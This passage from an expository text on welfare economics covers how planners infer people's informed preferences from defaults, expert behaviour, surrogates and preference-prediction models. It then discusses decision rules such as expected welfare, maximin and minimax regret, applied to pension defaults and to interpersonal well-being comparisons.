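For example, if 70% of well-informed retired teachers support a new bus route, the planner infers that about 70% of other retired teachers would support it if they were well informed. This gives a probability for each teacher but doesn't identify which teachers would support the route. The inference fails if whatever made some teachers well informed also affects what they want. Economists call this a *selection problem*.

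### People who ignore the default

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion compares the choices one person makes in different frames, but most data record only one choice per person. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what a planner can still learn from such data. In its example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising, and 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

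Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option a customer prefers.
- The customers who face each default are alike, for instance because the company assigned them at random.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- The default only ever pulls people towards itself, so nobody shares her data only when sharing takes extra effort.

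A customer who opts in has acted against the default, so she would also share her data if sharing were the default. The 40% who opt in therefore want to share, and by the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out want privacy. The other 25% follow whichever default they get, so their choices reveal nothing about their preferences. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or 53%, want to share. Among all customers, the proportion who want to share is between 40% (if none of the default-followers do) and 65% (if all of them do).

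These estimates depend heavily on the fourth assumption. Without it, up to 35% of customers could be contrarians who always reject the default. Only 5% would then demonstrably want to share, and the range for all customers would widen to between 5% and 100%.

A planner could narrow the range by assuming that default-followers want the same things as everyone else, which would put the overall figure at 53%. But people may follow a default because they are busy, poorly educated or indifferent, and any of these could be associated with different preferences. Goldin and Reck suggest looking for something that helps people choose without changing what they want, such as a simpler form. Suppose that with the simpler form, 45% share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so 95% of customers make the same choice under either default. Of the 20% of customers who stopped following the default, a quarter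 share and the rest refuse. The overall figure is between 45% and 50%, so the 53% estimate was too high.

Default-followers are the people whose preferences matter most when a government sets a default, as Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, points out, because nobody else's choice depends on it. In the 1990s, New Jersey made limited car insurance the default and Pennsylvania made full insurance the default. Knowing what most drivers wanted would not have shown either state what its default-followers wanted. (Goldin and Reck analyse the best choice of default in separate work.)

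Goldin and Reck apply their method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees enrolled, and afterwards 85.9% did. So 63.2% of employees were unaffected by the default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about the rest:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Default-followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
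|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They are no keener to enrol than the others | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want the same as others of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, they follow the default because they have less at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The second assumption has some support in the data. In groups where more employees chose consistently, whatever the default, a larger share of those consistent employees preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment.

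People who ignore the default can still be mistaken. In every group of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those who ignored the default preferred not to enrol. They may have been too impatient to save. Goldin and Reck suggest that they may instead have expected to leave within two years, before the employer's contributions became theirs to keep, and find that groups whose members left sooner were less keen to enrol. This makes the preference look more reasonable, but impatient people may also change jobs more often. The method corrects only for the effect of the default, so it recovers something weaker than an informed preference.

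### Simulating an informed electorate

Political scientists have tried to correct for lack of knowledge more directly. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, describes a method that Scott Althaus developed. Althaus doubts that a weekend of deliberation is enough to make people informed, because well-informed people have habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. The method therefore uses people who are already informed:

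1. Ask a representative sample for their opinions and demographic details, and test their political knowledge.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each opinion from a person's demographic profile and test score.
3. For each person, raise the test score to the maximum, keep everything else the same, and record the probability that the model now gives for each opinion.
4. Average these probabilities to estimate informed public opinion.

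Suppose a town has equal numbers of renters and homeowners, and half of each group is well informed. Among renters, 70% of the informed and 50% of the uninformed support a rent cap. Among homeowners, 30% of the informed and 40% of the uninformed support it. Overall support is 47.5%, but it would be 50% if the uninformed thought like the informed members of their own group. Support would rise by 20 points among uninformed renters and fall by 10 points among uninformed homeowners, so much of the change cancels out in the total.

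Studies of real opinion find the same pattern of large individual changes and smaller collective ones. Larry Bartels (1996) estimated that in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, the average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. He also estimated that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the approach to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. In later work that Ahlstrom-Vij reports, Althaus found an average change of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole.

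Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using such a model to decide elections. Everyone would vote, but the result would depend on how the model predicts they would have voted if informed. He illustrates this with a survey of 2,194 people in Britain that included six questions on political knowledge. Simulating full information raises support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%.

The prediction comes from comparing informed people with uninformed people, and it may be wrong because nobody assigned them to those groups at random. People who can name foreign leaders may also be more curious, or more comfortable with foreigners. If that is why they voted to remain, teaching other people the same facts would not change how those people vote, although the model predicts it would.

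Matching people on more characteristics doesn't fully solve this, because someone must decide what should stay the same when a person becomes informed. A model that holds nothing fixed gives everyone the opinions of the average informed person, while one that holds all of a person's attitudes fixed rules out any effect of information. Althaus holds characteristics such as income, religion and party fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij would not add authoritarian dispositions, even though they predict political opinions very well, because becoming informed early in life may affect whether they develop. That is a reasonable argument, but it assumes a person who grew up informed, and a voter who learned the facts this week might want something else. Survey data can't determine which specification is right, so the planner has to choose one and defend it, as with Leila's career.

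The knowledge tests are another weak point. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who know obscure political facts usually know a lot of relevant ones too, and cites evidence that scores on short tests correlate with interviewers' ratings of how informed people are. But Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, notes that people who do well on general political questions are often especially prone to partisan errors. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. If the best-informed Democrats tend to share such an error, the simulation will spread it to the rest.

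Researchers could test the method by simulating how opinions would change with full information, then teaching the facts to a random half of an uninformed sample. If teaching changed opinions much less than the simulation predicted, the prediction probably reflected other differences between informed and uninformed people as well as the effect of knowledge.

### Buying aspirin like a pharmacist

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. Paying more for Bayer is not necessarily a mistake, since some people may find a familiar brand comforting or more reliable. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) tried to separate such preferences from misinformation by looking at what experts buy. They combined American households' purchase records from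 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the shoppers' knowledge and occupations.

When pharmacists bought headache remedies, they chose national brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average household. If brands are really worth the same to both groups, much of the difference is due to other shoppers' mistakes. Bronnenberg and colleagues did several things to make this assumption plausible:

- They compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same market and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. Pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store's own brand.
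- They looked at people who were not currently employed, because working pharmacists might get free samples or discounts. Occupation still made a sizable difference.
- They looked only at shoppers who could name every active ingredient they were asked about and believed that store brands were just as safe. Among these shoppers, occupation and education made little difference.

The last result is the most persuasive because, if pharmacists simply had unusual tastes, we would expect them to keep buying differently from other shoppers who knew the same facts.

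Chefs bought the store's own brand of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But across 241 types of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by only 2% on average, and for 93 of those types chefs were more likely than other shoppers to buy one. The evidence therefore does not support calling brand loyalty a mistake for most food.

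Experts' choices are most useful as a guide to other people's informed preferences when expertise corrects beliefs without changing tastes. Learning pharmacology probably doesn't change how a headache feels, but learning about wine changes how wine tastes. A sommelier's favourite bottle may suit a beginner no better than caviar suited Griffin before he learned to appreciate it. Even with aspirin, Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that a customer who learns the truth about Bayer may be worse off if believing in the brand makes it relieve pain better.

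### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in much of the world ask a relative or another *surrogate* to decide as the patient would have, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that acting on that decision is right.

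Researchers test surrogates by asking competent patients what treatment they would want in a hypothetical situation and asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median accuracy of 71% across studies of dementia and similar conditions, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. It also includes a few studies in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted better. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), discussion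 seems mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much patients' answers vary. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that always gives whichever answer was most common among the patients, a comparison that one can calculate from the published results:

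| Choice | Surrogate was right | Most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse than the rule every time. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because nobody knows the most common answer before surveying patients. But it shows that 96% accuracy can reflect general agreement about a treatment rather than insight into a particular husband or mother.

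Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of this kind they had derived from opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. Although the rule used nothing about the patient except the prognosis, it was right 78.5% of the time. In the same scenarios, surrogates who were relatives and had known the patient for years were right 78.4% of the time. Many scenarios gave no figures, so the researchers had to judge whether each one described the patient's prospects positively or negatively. They also think the scenarios they could use were easier than average.

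### From surveys to digital twins

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* that would improve on such a rule by using demographic data. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public about hypothetical treatments and record each person's age, sex and other characteristics. A doctor could then enter an unconscious patient's details and learn what similar people wanted. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the patient probably would too.

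In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) go further and suggest training a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions, or questionnaires that the patient filled in while competent. They call this a "digital psychological twin", which doctors and relatives could ask what the patient would want. The model might predict that a young woman in a vegetative state would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

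In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues describe an early predictor built with other machine-learning methods. They used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models: one on demographic data, one on data that medical records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about individual preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, which they describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. But those estimates come from different patients and different questions. If 70% of the Swiss respondents had given the same answer, a predictor that always guessed that answer would also have scored 70%. A fair test would use the same questions to compare the accuracy of the model, the patients' own relatives, and a predictor that always guesses the most common answer.

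Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, also cite a study in which a language model personalized with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values. The model matched people's answers about 85% as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that matches 68% of them scores 85%, although it gets almost a third of the answers wrong. Earp and colleagues expect success with other preferences to carry over to medical ones, but they had not finished a detailed prototype of their own design when they wrote the paper.

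Starke and Jox worry that a personalized language model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Average accuracy can hide this failure. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 10 would want one. A model that predicts refusal for everybody is right 90% of the time, but following it would let 10 people die who wanted to live. A model that correctly identifies 6 of those 10, but wrongly predicts that 6 of the other 90 want a ventilator, is also right 90% of the time. Following it would let 4 people die who wanted to live and put 6 on a ventilator against their wishes, which doctors can at least reverse if better evidence turns up. Tests should therefore measure how often a model recognizes patients with unusual preferences.

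### Predicting an answer or an informed preference

All these tests check whether a prediction matches what a person actually says. Predicting what she would say if well informed is harder, and a method that passes these tests may still fail at it.

Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would refuse dialysis, but 25 of the 60 say so only because they don't realize how well most patients adapt, so only 35 would refuse if informed. In a standard test against stated preferences, predicting refusal for everyone would score 60% and predicting acceptance would score 40%. But if doctors followed the higher-scoring prediction, 65 people would miss out on dialysis that they would want if informed. If doctors followed the other prediction, 35 people would get dialysis that they would not want if informed.

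Developers face this problem as soon as they choose what to train a system on. In a BMJ blog post, developers of a tool to help with resuscitation decisions ask whether the tool should predict the instruction a patient had on file, the one the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after discussion. The first is the easiest to find in hospital records, but it may only record what the patient said when tired and talking to a doctor in a hurry.

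Researchers could get closer to informed preferences by collecting different data. They could survey people about their treatment preferences, give them a decision aid and time to think, and survey them again. A model could learn to predict the second set of answers from what was known about each person before the decision aid, and researchers could test it on people whose answers were left out of its training. This would show whether the model can predict the effect of a decision aid, but not the effect of the full and vivid information that Railton requires.

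Researchers cannot directly check a prediction about a patient who is already unconscious. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it and after any recovery. But even a patient who recovers may misjudge what she would have said before, because serious illness can change what people value.

### Objections to using the predictions

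According to philosophers such as John and Sharadin, predicting a patient's choice accurately is not enough to respect her autonomy. The strictest version of this view is that doctors should consider only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered. The fact that 90% of women her age refuse tube feeding was probably never one of her reasons. Earp and colleagues designed the personalized predictor partly to answer this objection. It might find an email that the patient wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying she would never want to be kept alive in that state. Her family could read the email and judge how seriously she meant it. They should rely on it more than on the model's explanation, because a language model can generate a plausible reason that had no influence on its prediction.

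Earp and colleagues also argue that it helps to know whether a grandfather wanted treatment even if nobody knows why. This is a good reply when the alternative is a relative's guess, which may also rest on generalizations about people his age.

Mainz objects that patients may care who makes the decision as well as what it is. A man might reasonably want his wife to choose for him even if a computer would predict his wishes better. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor. But most people never record such instructions, so hospitals would still need a policy for them.

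Using private messages and social media also raises questions of consent and accuracy. Earp and colleagues would ask people's permission before they lose capacity, and note that a hospital could run the model on its own computers without sending data elsewhere. Some critics object that people present a flattering version of themselves online. People may also do this when discussing end-of-life care in front of their family, so this is a reason to use several sources and give less weight to anything written for an audience.

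*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but many wanted surrogates to control how doctors used it. They also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the system might be biased against minority groups. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have wanted.

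Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgement or settle disputes between them. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor that is only as accurate as surrogates could still help patients who have no relatives, and could ease the burden on surrogates who do not want to decide alone. These positions are compatible, because a prediction can be useful evidence without being accurate enough to overrule a surrogate.

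Suppose a patient's wife and a predictor each guess his yes-or-no decision correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and when they agree, they will be right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the doctor has good reason to postpone anything irreversible. Their agreement is less reassuring if both rely on the same stereotype, so it matters whether the predictor uses information about the patient that his wife doesn't have.

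## Deciding for one person whose preference is uncertain

A doctor with conflicting evidence about a patient's preference can postpone an irreversible decision, but not forever. More data may not help if the patient's behaviour fits several preferences equally well. The doctor must then act without knowing which of them is right.

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treat this problem like choosing for a group. They assume that a person has a true preference, that her choices are consistent within each frame, and that her choices in some frame reveal the true preference. The planner does not know which frame that is. Each frame supplies a candidate preference, and the planner combines the candidates in a social welfare function as if they belonged to different people.

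Suppose Marta has kept the same pension contribution for years, and her employer does not know why. Changing the rate may be a real burden to her, because she finds financial decisions exhausting. Or she may have a bias towards leaving things as they are, and changing the rate would cost her almost nothing. Her employer could make her choose a rate every year (policy A), send her a short optional form (B) or leave her alone (C). These invented scores show how good each policy is for her:

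| Policy | If her inertia is a bias | If it reflects a real cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: compulsory choice | 10 | 2 |
| B: optional form | 7 | 6 |
| C: no contact | 1 | 8 |

The analogy with a group is limited, because sacrificing a member of a group leaves somebody worse off, while sacrificing a candidate preference that Marta doesn't actually hold leaves nobody worse off. Fairness is therefore a reason to protect the worst-off member of a group, but not the candidate preference that a policy satisfies least.

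The assumptions can also fail. If Marta never notices one of the rates, however the employer presents them, her choices can't reveal what she thinks of it. She may also have no settled preference until somebody asks her. Naik and Reck acknowledge this second possibility, but think that assuming an unknown true preference at least clarifies what people disagree about.

### Dominance, expected welfare and maximin

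Suppose the employer also considers policy D, which scores 6 if Marta's inertia is a bias and 5 if it reflects a real cost. B is better than D in both cases, so the employer can reject D without knowing which is true. This rule is called *dominance*, and it is the idea behind Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. It is safe as long as Marta's true preference is one of the two being considered, but it cannot rank A, B and C.

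A planner who wants a complete ranking has to trade off the candidate preferences against each other. Naik and Reck show that if the ranking respects dominance and has no sudden jumps, it can depend only on how good each policy is under each candidate preference. Suppose the employer prefers A to another policy that is exactly as good as A for Marta under both candidates, because compulsory choice seems more dignified. Adding a penny to Marta's pay under the other policy would make it better for her than A under both. Because the ranking has no sudden jumps, the employer would still prefer A, which violates dominance.

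The *expected welfare* rule gives each candidate a weight. If p is the probability that Marta's inertia is a bias, the three policies score

A: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

B: 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p

C: 1p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p

C is best if p is below 1/4, B is best if p is between 1/4 and 4/7 (about 57%), and A is best if p is above 4/7. This rule follows from applying the independence axiom of expected utility theory to the planner's uncertainty about Marta.

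For cases where an employer cannot defend any single value of p, Naik and Reck weaken the independence axiom and assume that the planner prefers to hedge. The resulting *maximin* rule scores each policy at the plausible value of p that is worst for it and picks the policy with the highest score. If every value from 0 to 1 is plausible, the scores are 2 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, so B wins. If only values from 0.6 to 0.8 are plausible, A scores 6.8 and B scores 6.6, so A wins. The rule can therefore be very or only slightly cautious, depending on the range.

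A planner who accepts a single value of p can still be cautious by giving extra weight to low scores. For example, an employer who averages the square roots of the scores would choose A over B only if p exceeded about 0.67. At p = 0.6, this employer would pick B even though A has the higher average score, because the two candidates' scores for B are much closer together.

*Minimax regret* is another rule for planners without a single set of probabilities. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A's largest regret is 6 (if the cost is real, A scores 2 and C scores 8), B's is 3 and C's is 9, so this rule also picks B. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes using it to choose climate policy when several climate models are credible.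 *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that economists can give up the unrealistic aim of finding optimal policies and still have reason to study people's mistakes.

Hedging can also favour lotteries. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), a planner who maximizes expected welfare generally has no reason to randomize, but a maximin planner sometimes does. A lottery with a 7/8 chance of B and a 1/8 chance of C gives Marta an average score of 6.25 on either view, while B alone guarantees only 6. The employer might find the lottery hard to explain to her if it picked C and her inertia turned out to be a bias.

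### Where the weights come from

A weight of 0.6 on the bias view can mean a 60% chance that the whole cost is imaginary. It can also mean that 60% of the cost is certainly imaginary and the rest is real, or it can be the employer's moral judgement about how much the view should count. The expected welfare rule leads to the same policy in each case, but evidence about Marta's psychology is unlikely to change the weight if it is a moral judgement.

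Naik and Reck review several ways to find the weights:

- A planner can start from a principle. For example, someone who thinks preferences ought to be consistent over time may give all the weight to a person's long-term plans and none to her impulses.
- A planner can copy the preferences of people who seem free of the bias, as in the comparison of pharmacists with other shoppers, provided that both groups really want the same things.
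- Researchers can ask people how much they would pay to receive a nudge, or to avoid it. This assumes that people can predict how it will affect them.
- Economists can work backwards from existing policies. A government that deliberately sets an unattractive default, to make people choose, seems to regard inertia as a bias. This shows what officials believed, but not whether they were right.

Each method relies on a value judgement that data cannot test, but the planner can sometimes avoid the hardest part of it. Suppose a person lives for three periods and, in each one, cares twice as much about current consumption as about consumption in either of the other two. If the planner gives her three perspectives equal weight, each period gets a total weight of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The planner then treats all periods equally, as a perfectly patient person would, without deciding whether her impatience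 is a bias. The totals would be unequal if she were impatient only when young.

### Putting the candidates on one scale

In Marta's table, a point on one view counts the same as a point on the other, but the units are as arbitrary here as they are between two people. If the employer doubled the scores in the real-cost column, A would beat B only if p were above 8/11 (about 73%).

Maximin also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 6 to every score in the real-cost column doesn't change the expected welfare rule's choice, because each policy gains the same amount. But the lowest scores become 8 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C, so maximin switches from B to A. Minimax regret still picks B, because it uses only differences within each column.

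Naik and Reck suggest measuring welfare in money from a starting point where the candidates agree. If Marta already has the contribution rate she wants, she has no form to fill in, so she is plausibly equally well off on both views, and extra money is plausibly worth the same to her on both. The employer can then ask what change in her pay from that starting point would be as good or bad for her as each policy. Compulsory choice might be equivalent to losing nothing on the bias view and £400 on the real-cost view. The employer still has to decide whether to give large losses more than proportional weight.

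When the candidates differ in their attitude to risk, *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) offers a similar solution. A *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that is as good as a gamble. If an investment is as good as a sure £5,000 under one candidate and a sure £4,000 under another, the planner can compare the two in pounds. Someone unsure of her own attitude to risk could use the same method.

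It is harder to agree on a starting point for impatience. On the usual scale, an impatient perspective always has at least as much utility as the patient one, because it gives extra weight to the current period. A maximin planner would therefore always follow the patient perspective. Naik and Reck say it is debatable whether this is a real argument for patience or just a product of a dubious scale.

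### Pension defaults

The choice between A and the other policies resembles one that employers face when they set a default pension contribution. Many employees keep the default, as if changing it were a great burden. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2022) ask what an employer should do without knowing whether that burden is real. They find that the employer should make people choose if the burden is mostly imaginary, but should usually set the default that leads the fewest people to opt out if it is mostly real.

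If the cost is entirely imaginary, compulsory choice gives everyone the option she wants at no cost, so no policy can do better. If the cost is entirely real, anyone who would have kept a default is better off keeping it. Compulsory choice then hurts these people and helps nobody, so it is worse than any default.

In a 2020 draft, Goldin and Reck illustrated this with data from an American company that matched half of each employee's contributions, up to contributions of 6% of pay. For an employee earning the median salary of $40,000, the apparent cost of opting out averaged $2,028. If the employer could only set a default between 0% and 15%, 6% was best regardless of how much of that cost was real. If the employer could also require employees to choose for themselves, the best policy depended on whether the real part was more or less than 8% of the total, or about $162.

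Goldin and Reck priced employees' time at $19 an hour to judge which side of this line is more plausible. At that price, choosing a rate would have to take more than eight hours to cost $162, which seems too long. This favours compulsory choice, but compulsory choice also risks a much larger loss. Compared with giving everyone her preferred rate for free, the 6% default costs an employee on the median salary between $160 and $200 on average, while compulsory choice costs between nothing and $1,760, depending on how much of the cost is real. An employer who is 85% sure that the cost is entirely imaginary, and thinks there is a 15% chance that it is entirely real, should therefore still set the default, because the expected loss from compulsory choice is 0.15 × $1,760 = $264, which is more than the default's $160 to $200.

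People who choose for themselves may also choose badly. In the same data, compulsory choice is no longer the best policy if active choosers save about 7% too little on average, even if choosing is no burden to them. An employer who requires a choice therefore has to rely on employees' judgement about how much to save, but not about whether filling in the form is worth the effort.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, find a different tipping point. Suppose opting out really costs $30. People who treat that cost accurately keep the default if it is less than $30 worse than their preferred option. If preferred options are spread evenly around the default, and the loss grows with the square of the distance, those who keep it lose $10 on average and save $30. If people treat the cost as $120, they keep worse defaults and lose $40 on average, which is more than the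 $30 they save. The average loss equals the saving when people exaggerate the cost threefold, so that is the tipping point.

This result applies when the cost of opting out is small and few people want exactly the same option. If many people share a preferred option, making it the default can be best even when they exaggerate the cost much more than threefold. In the pension data, the employer's match gives many employees a reason to contribute exactly 6%, which probably helps explain the 8% threshold. That threshold corresponds to exaggerating the cost about twelvefold.

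Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Rationalizations and mistakes* that the same doubt arises when people stay with an unsuitable health plan or do not claim benefits.

### Is caution neutral?

In the pension case, the maximin rule favours one of the two views. Measured from the starting point where they agree, the views differ only about a cost. Adding a cost can never make an employee better off, so the worst case is always the one that gives the cost the largest weight the planner considers plausible. Naik and Reck show that when the employer does not know which rate an employee wants, widening the range of plausible weights can switch the recommendation from an extreme default, which makes people choose, to a moderate one. An employer who accepts this recommendation has given more weight to the employee's apparent dislike of choosing, and should be ready to defend that judgement.

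Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects to planners imposing their own caution on other people. He discusses Ann, who will go blind without treatment. A familiar treatment has a 50% chance of curing her, and a new one has an unknown chance. According to a theory by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, exposure to unknown odds is itself a burden, so her doctor should favour the familiar treatment. Jabarian replies that if Ann is willing to face unknown odds for the chance of a better life, the doctor cannot reasonably justify overruling her. Ann is uncertain about a medicine rather than about what she wants, but the objection partly applies to uncertain preferences too. If a patient told her family, "If you aren't sure what I'd want, take the best bet," that would be a good reason not to use maximin on her behalf.

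Caution can also lead to a worse choice if it is applied one step at a time. In a simplified version of Jabarian's argument, a treatment works if two balls drawn from an urn have the same colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. An urn with equal numbers of red and black balls gives a 50% chance of success. An urn with an unknown mixture gives at least 50%, and 58% if seven in ten balls are red. A doctor who compares complete plans can see that the unknown urn is at least as good, but one who avoids it at each draw gives up the possibility of a higher chance of success.

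Some evidence suggests that caution about unknown odds is not just confusion. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that explaining a decision more clearly moved people's choices towards those that theories of ambiguity aversion predict. But the participants were choosing for themselves, and someone who likes to be cautious with her own money may not think others should be cautious on her behalf.

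Expected welfare is not neutral either, since somebody has to choose p and the scale. Manski argues that a society cannot avoid relying on values when uncertainty limits what it can know about its policies. Marta's employer can at least report that A is better than B only if p is above 4/7, so that people who disagree about p can see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

### Keeping options open

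Waiting can be worthwhile if the planner might learn more. Suppose the employer thinks p is 0.5. B is then the best policy, with an expected score of 6.5. If the employer could find out the truth before choosing, it would pick whichever of A and C was better and score (10 + 8)/2 = 9 on average. Waiting would therefore be worth up to 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 points.

Real evidence is less reliable. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever view was true, would raise the average to 7.5, so it would be worth 1 point. A study that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the employer would choose B whatever the result.

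Goldin and Reck suggest two kinds of evidence for the pension case. Researchers could measure how opting out affects people's reported well-being, or look at what people pay to avoid similar paperwork. Neither would settle whether a dislike of forms should count if the person herself thinks it is silly, so waiting is valuable only for the part of the uncertainty that evidence could reduce.

Policy B suits an employer who expects to learn more, because it does reasonably well on both views and is easy to replace. A doctor might similarly choose a treatment that leaves surgery possible later. But waiting can cost money. If the employer in the pension data left someone on the median salary out of the plan for a year while it studied the question, she could lose $1,200 in matching contributions. Keeping an option open also does little for someone who never uses it. Under policy C, Marta can change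 her contribution whenever she likes, but she hasn't done so for years.

Asking Marta to choose is a good way to learn her preference if she understands the options and finds choosing easy. But Bernheim and Mueller Gastell warn that if people have to work out what they want, charging them for keeping the default might just lead them to pick something slightly different from it without much thought. The employer would then learn little about Marta's preference from her choice, and she would still have had the trouble of making it.

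A gentler version would let her decline to choose. This would spare her the burden if it is real, but if her inertia is a bias, the same bias will probably lead her to decline.

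## Comparing the well-being of different people

Marta's employer needed a common scale for two views of one employee, while a planner who serves many people needs a common scale for all of them. Perfect knowledge of everyone's idealized preferences would not provide that scale. In the example of Emily and Faruk, doubling Faruk's utility numbers reversed the planner's choice without changing anybody's preferences. The planner cannot find out which numbers to use by asking more questions about the two policies, or about gambles between them, because both sets of numbers imply the same answers. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the planner should add up weighted utilities, but the theorem does not show how to find the weights.

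Greaves and Lederman think that some comparisons of well-being between people are plainly true, though some economists have concluded that such comparisons are meaningless. For example, if Donald gives $5 to a charity that buys mosquito nets, he loses less well-being than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure can explain this by comparing states of the brain. Preference theorists have more difficulty explaining it, because they start with a separate ranking for each person.

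Economists sometimes try to avoid comparing people's well-being by approving any policy whose winners could compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman object that this in effect treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everybody, however rich they are.

### Extended preferences

Harsanyi looked for preferences that compare being one person with being another. Suppose Makena and Laurence are each choosing between meat and fish. Makena may prefer eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Philosophers call this an *extended preference*. A complete set of extended preferences ranks lives across people, and if it also covers gambles, it puts everyone's utilities on one scale.

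Greaves and Lederman argue that such a preference can make sense even though Makena could not be Laurence. They point out that a deluded man can believe he is David Hume, which is equally impossible, and say that whatever explains his belief should also explain her preference. Makena doesn't have to be confused about who she is, because people often prefer things they know are not true, as when a sick person prefers being well.

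The bigger problem is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought they would all agree if the description of each life included the causes of that person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from John Broome, in which Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga prefers an academic's life, with an academic's tastes and the upbringing that produced them, to a banker's life with a banker's tastes and upbringing. Neil prefers the reverse. Adding upbringings to the descriptions does not undo the effect of Olga's and Neil's own upbringings on their preferences.

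Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of dealing with this disagreement has serious drawbacks. If extended preferences only have to be consistent and well informed, they can conflict with what people want for themselves. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer policy W to policy Z for their own lives, but everyone would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under W, and Neil under Z than Olga under W. A theory that respects all these preferences ranks Olga under W as better off than Olga under Z, Olga under Z as better off than Neil under W, Neil under W as better off than Neil under Z, and Neil under Z as better off than Olga under W, which implies that Olga under W is better off than herself.

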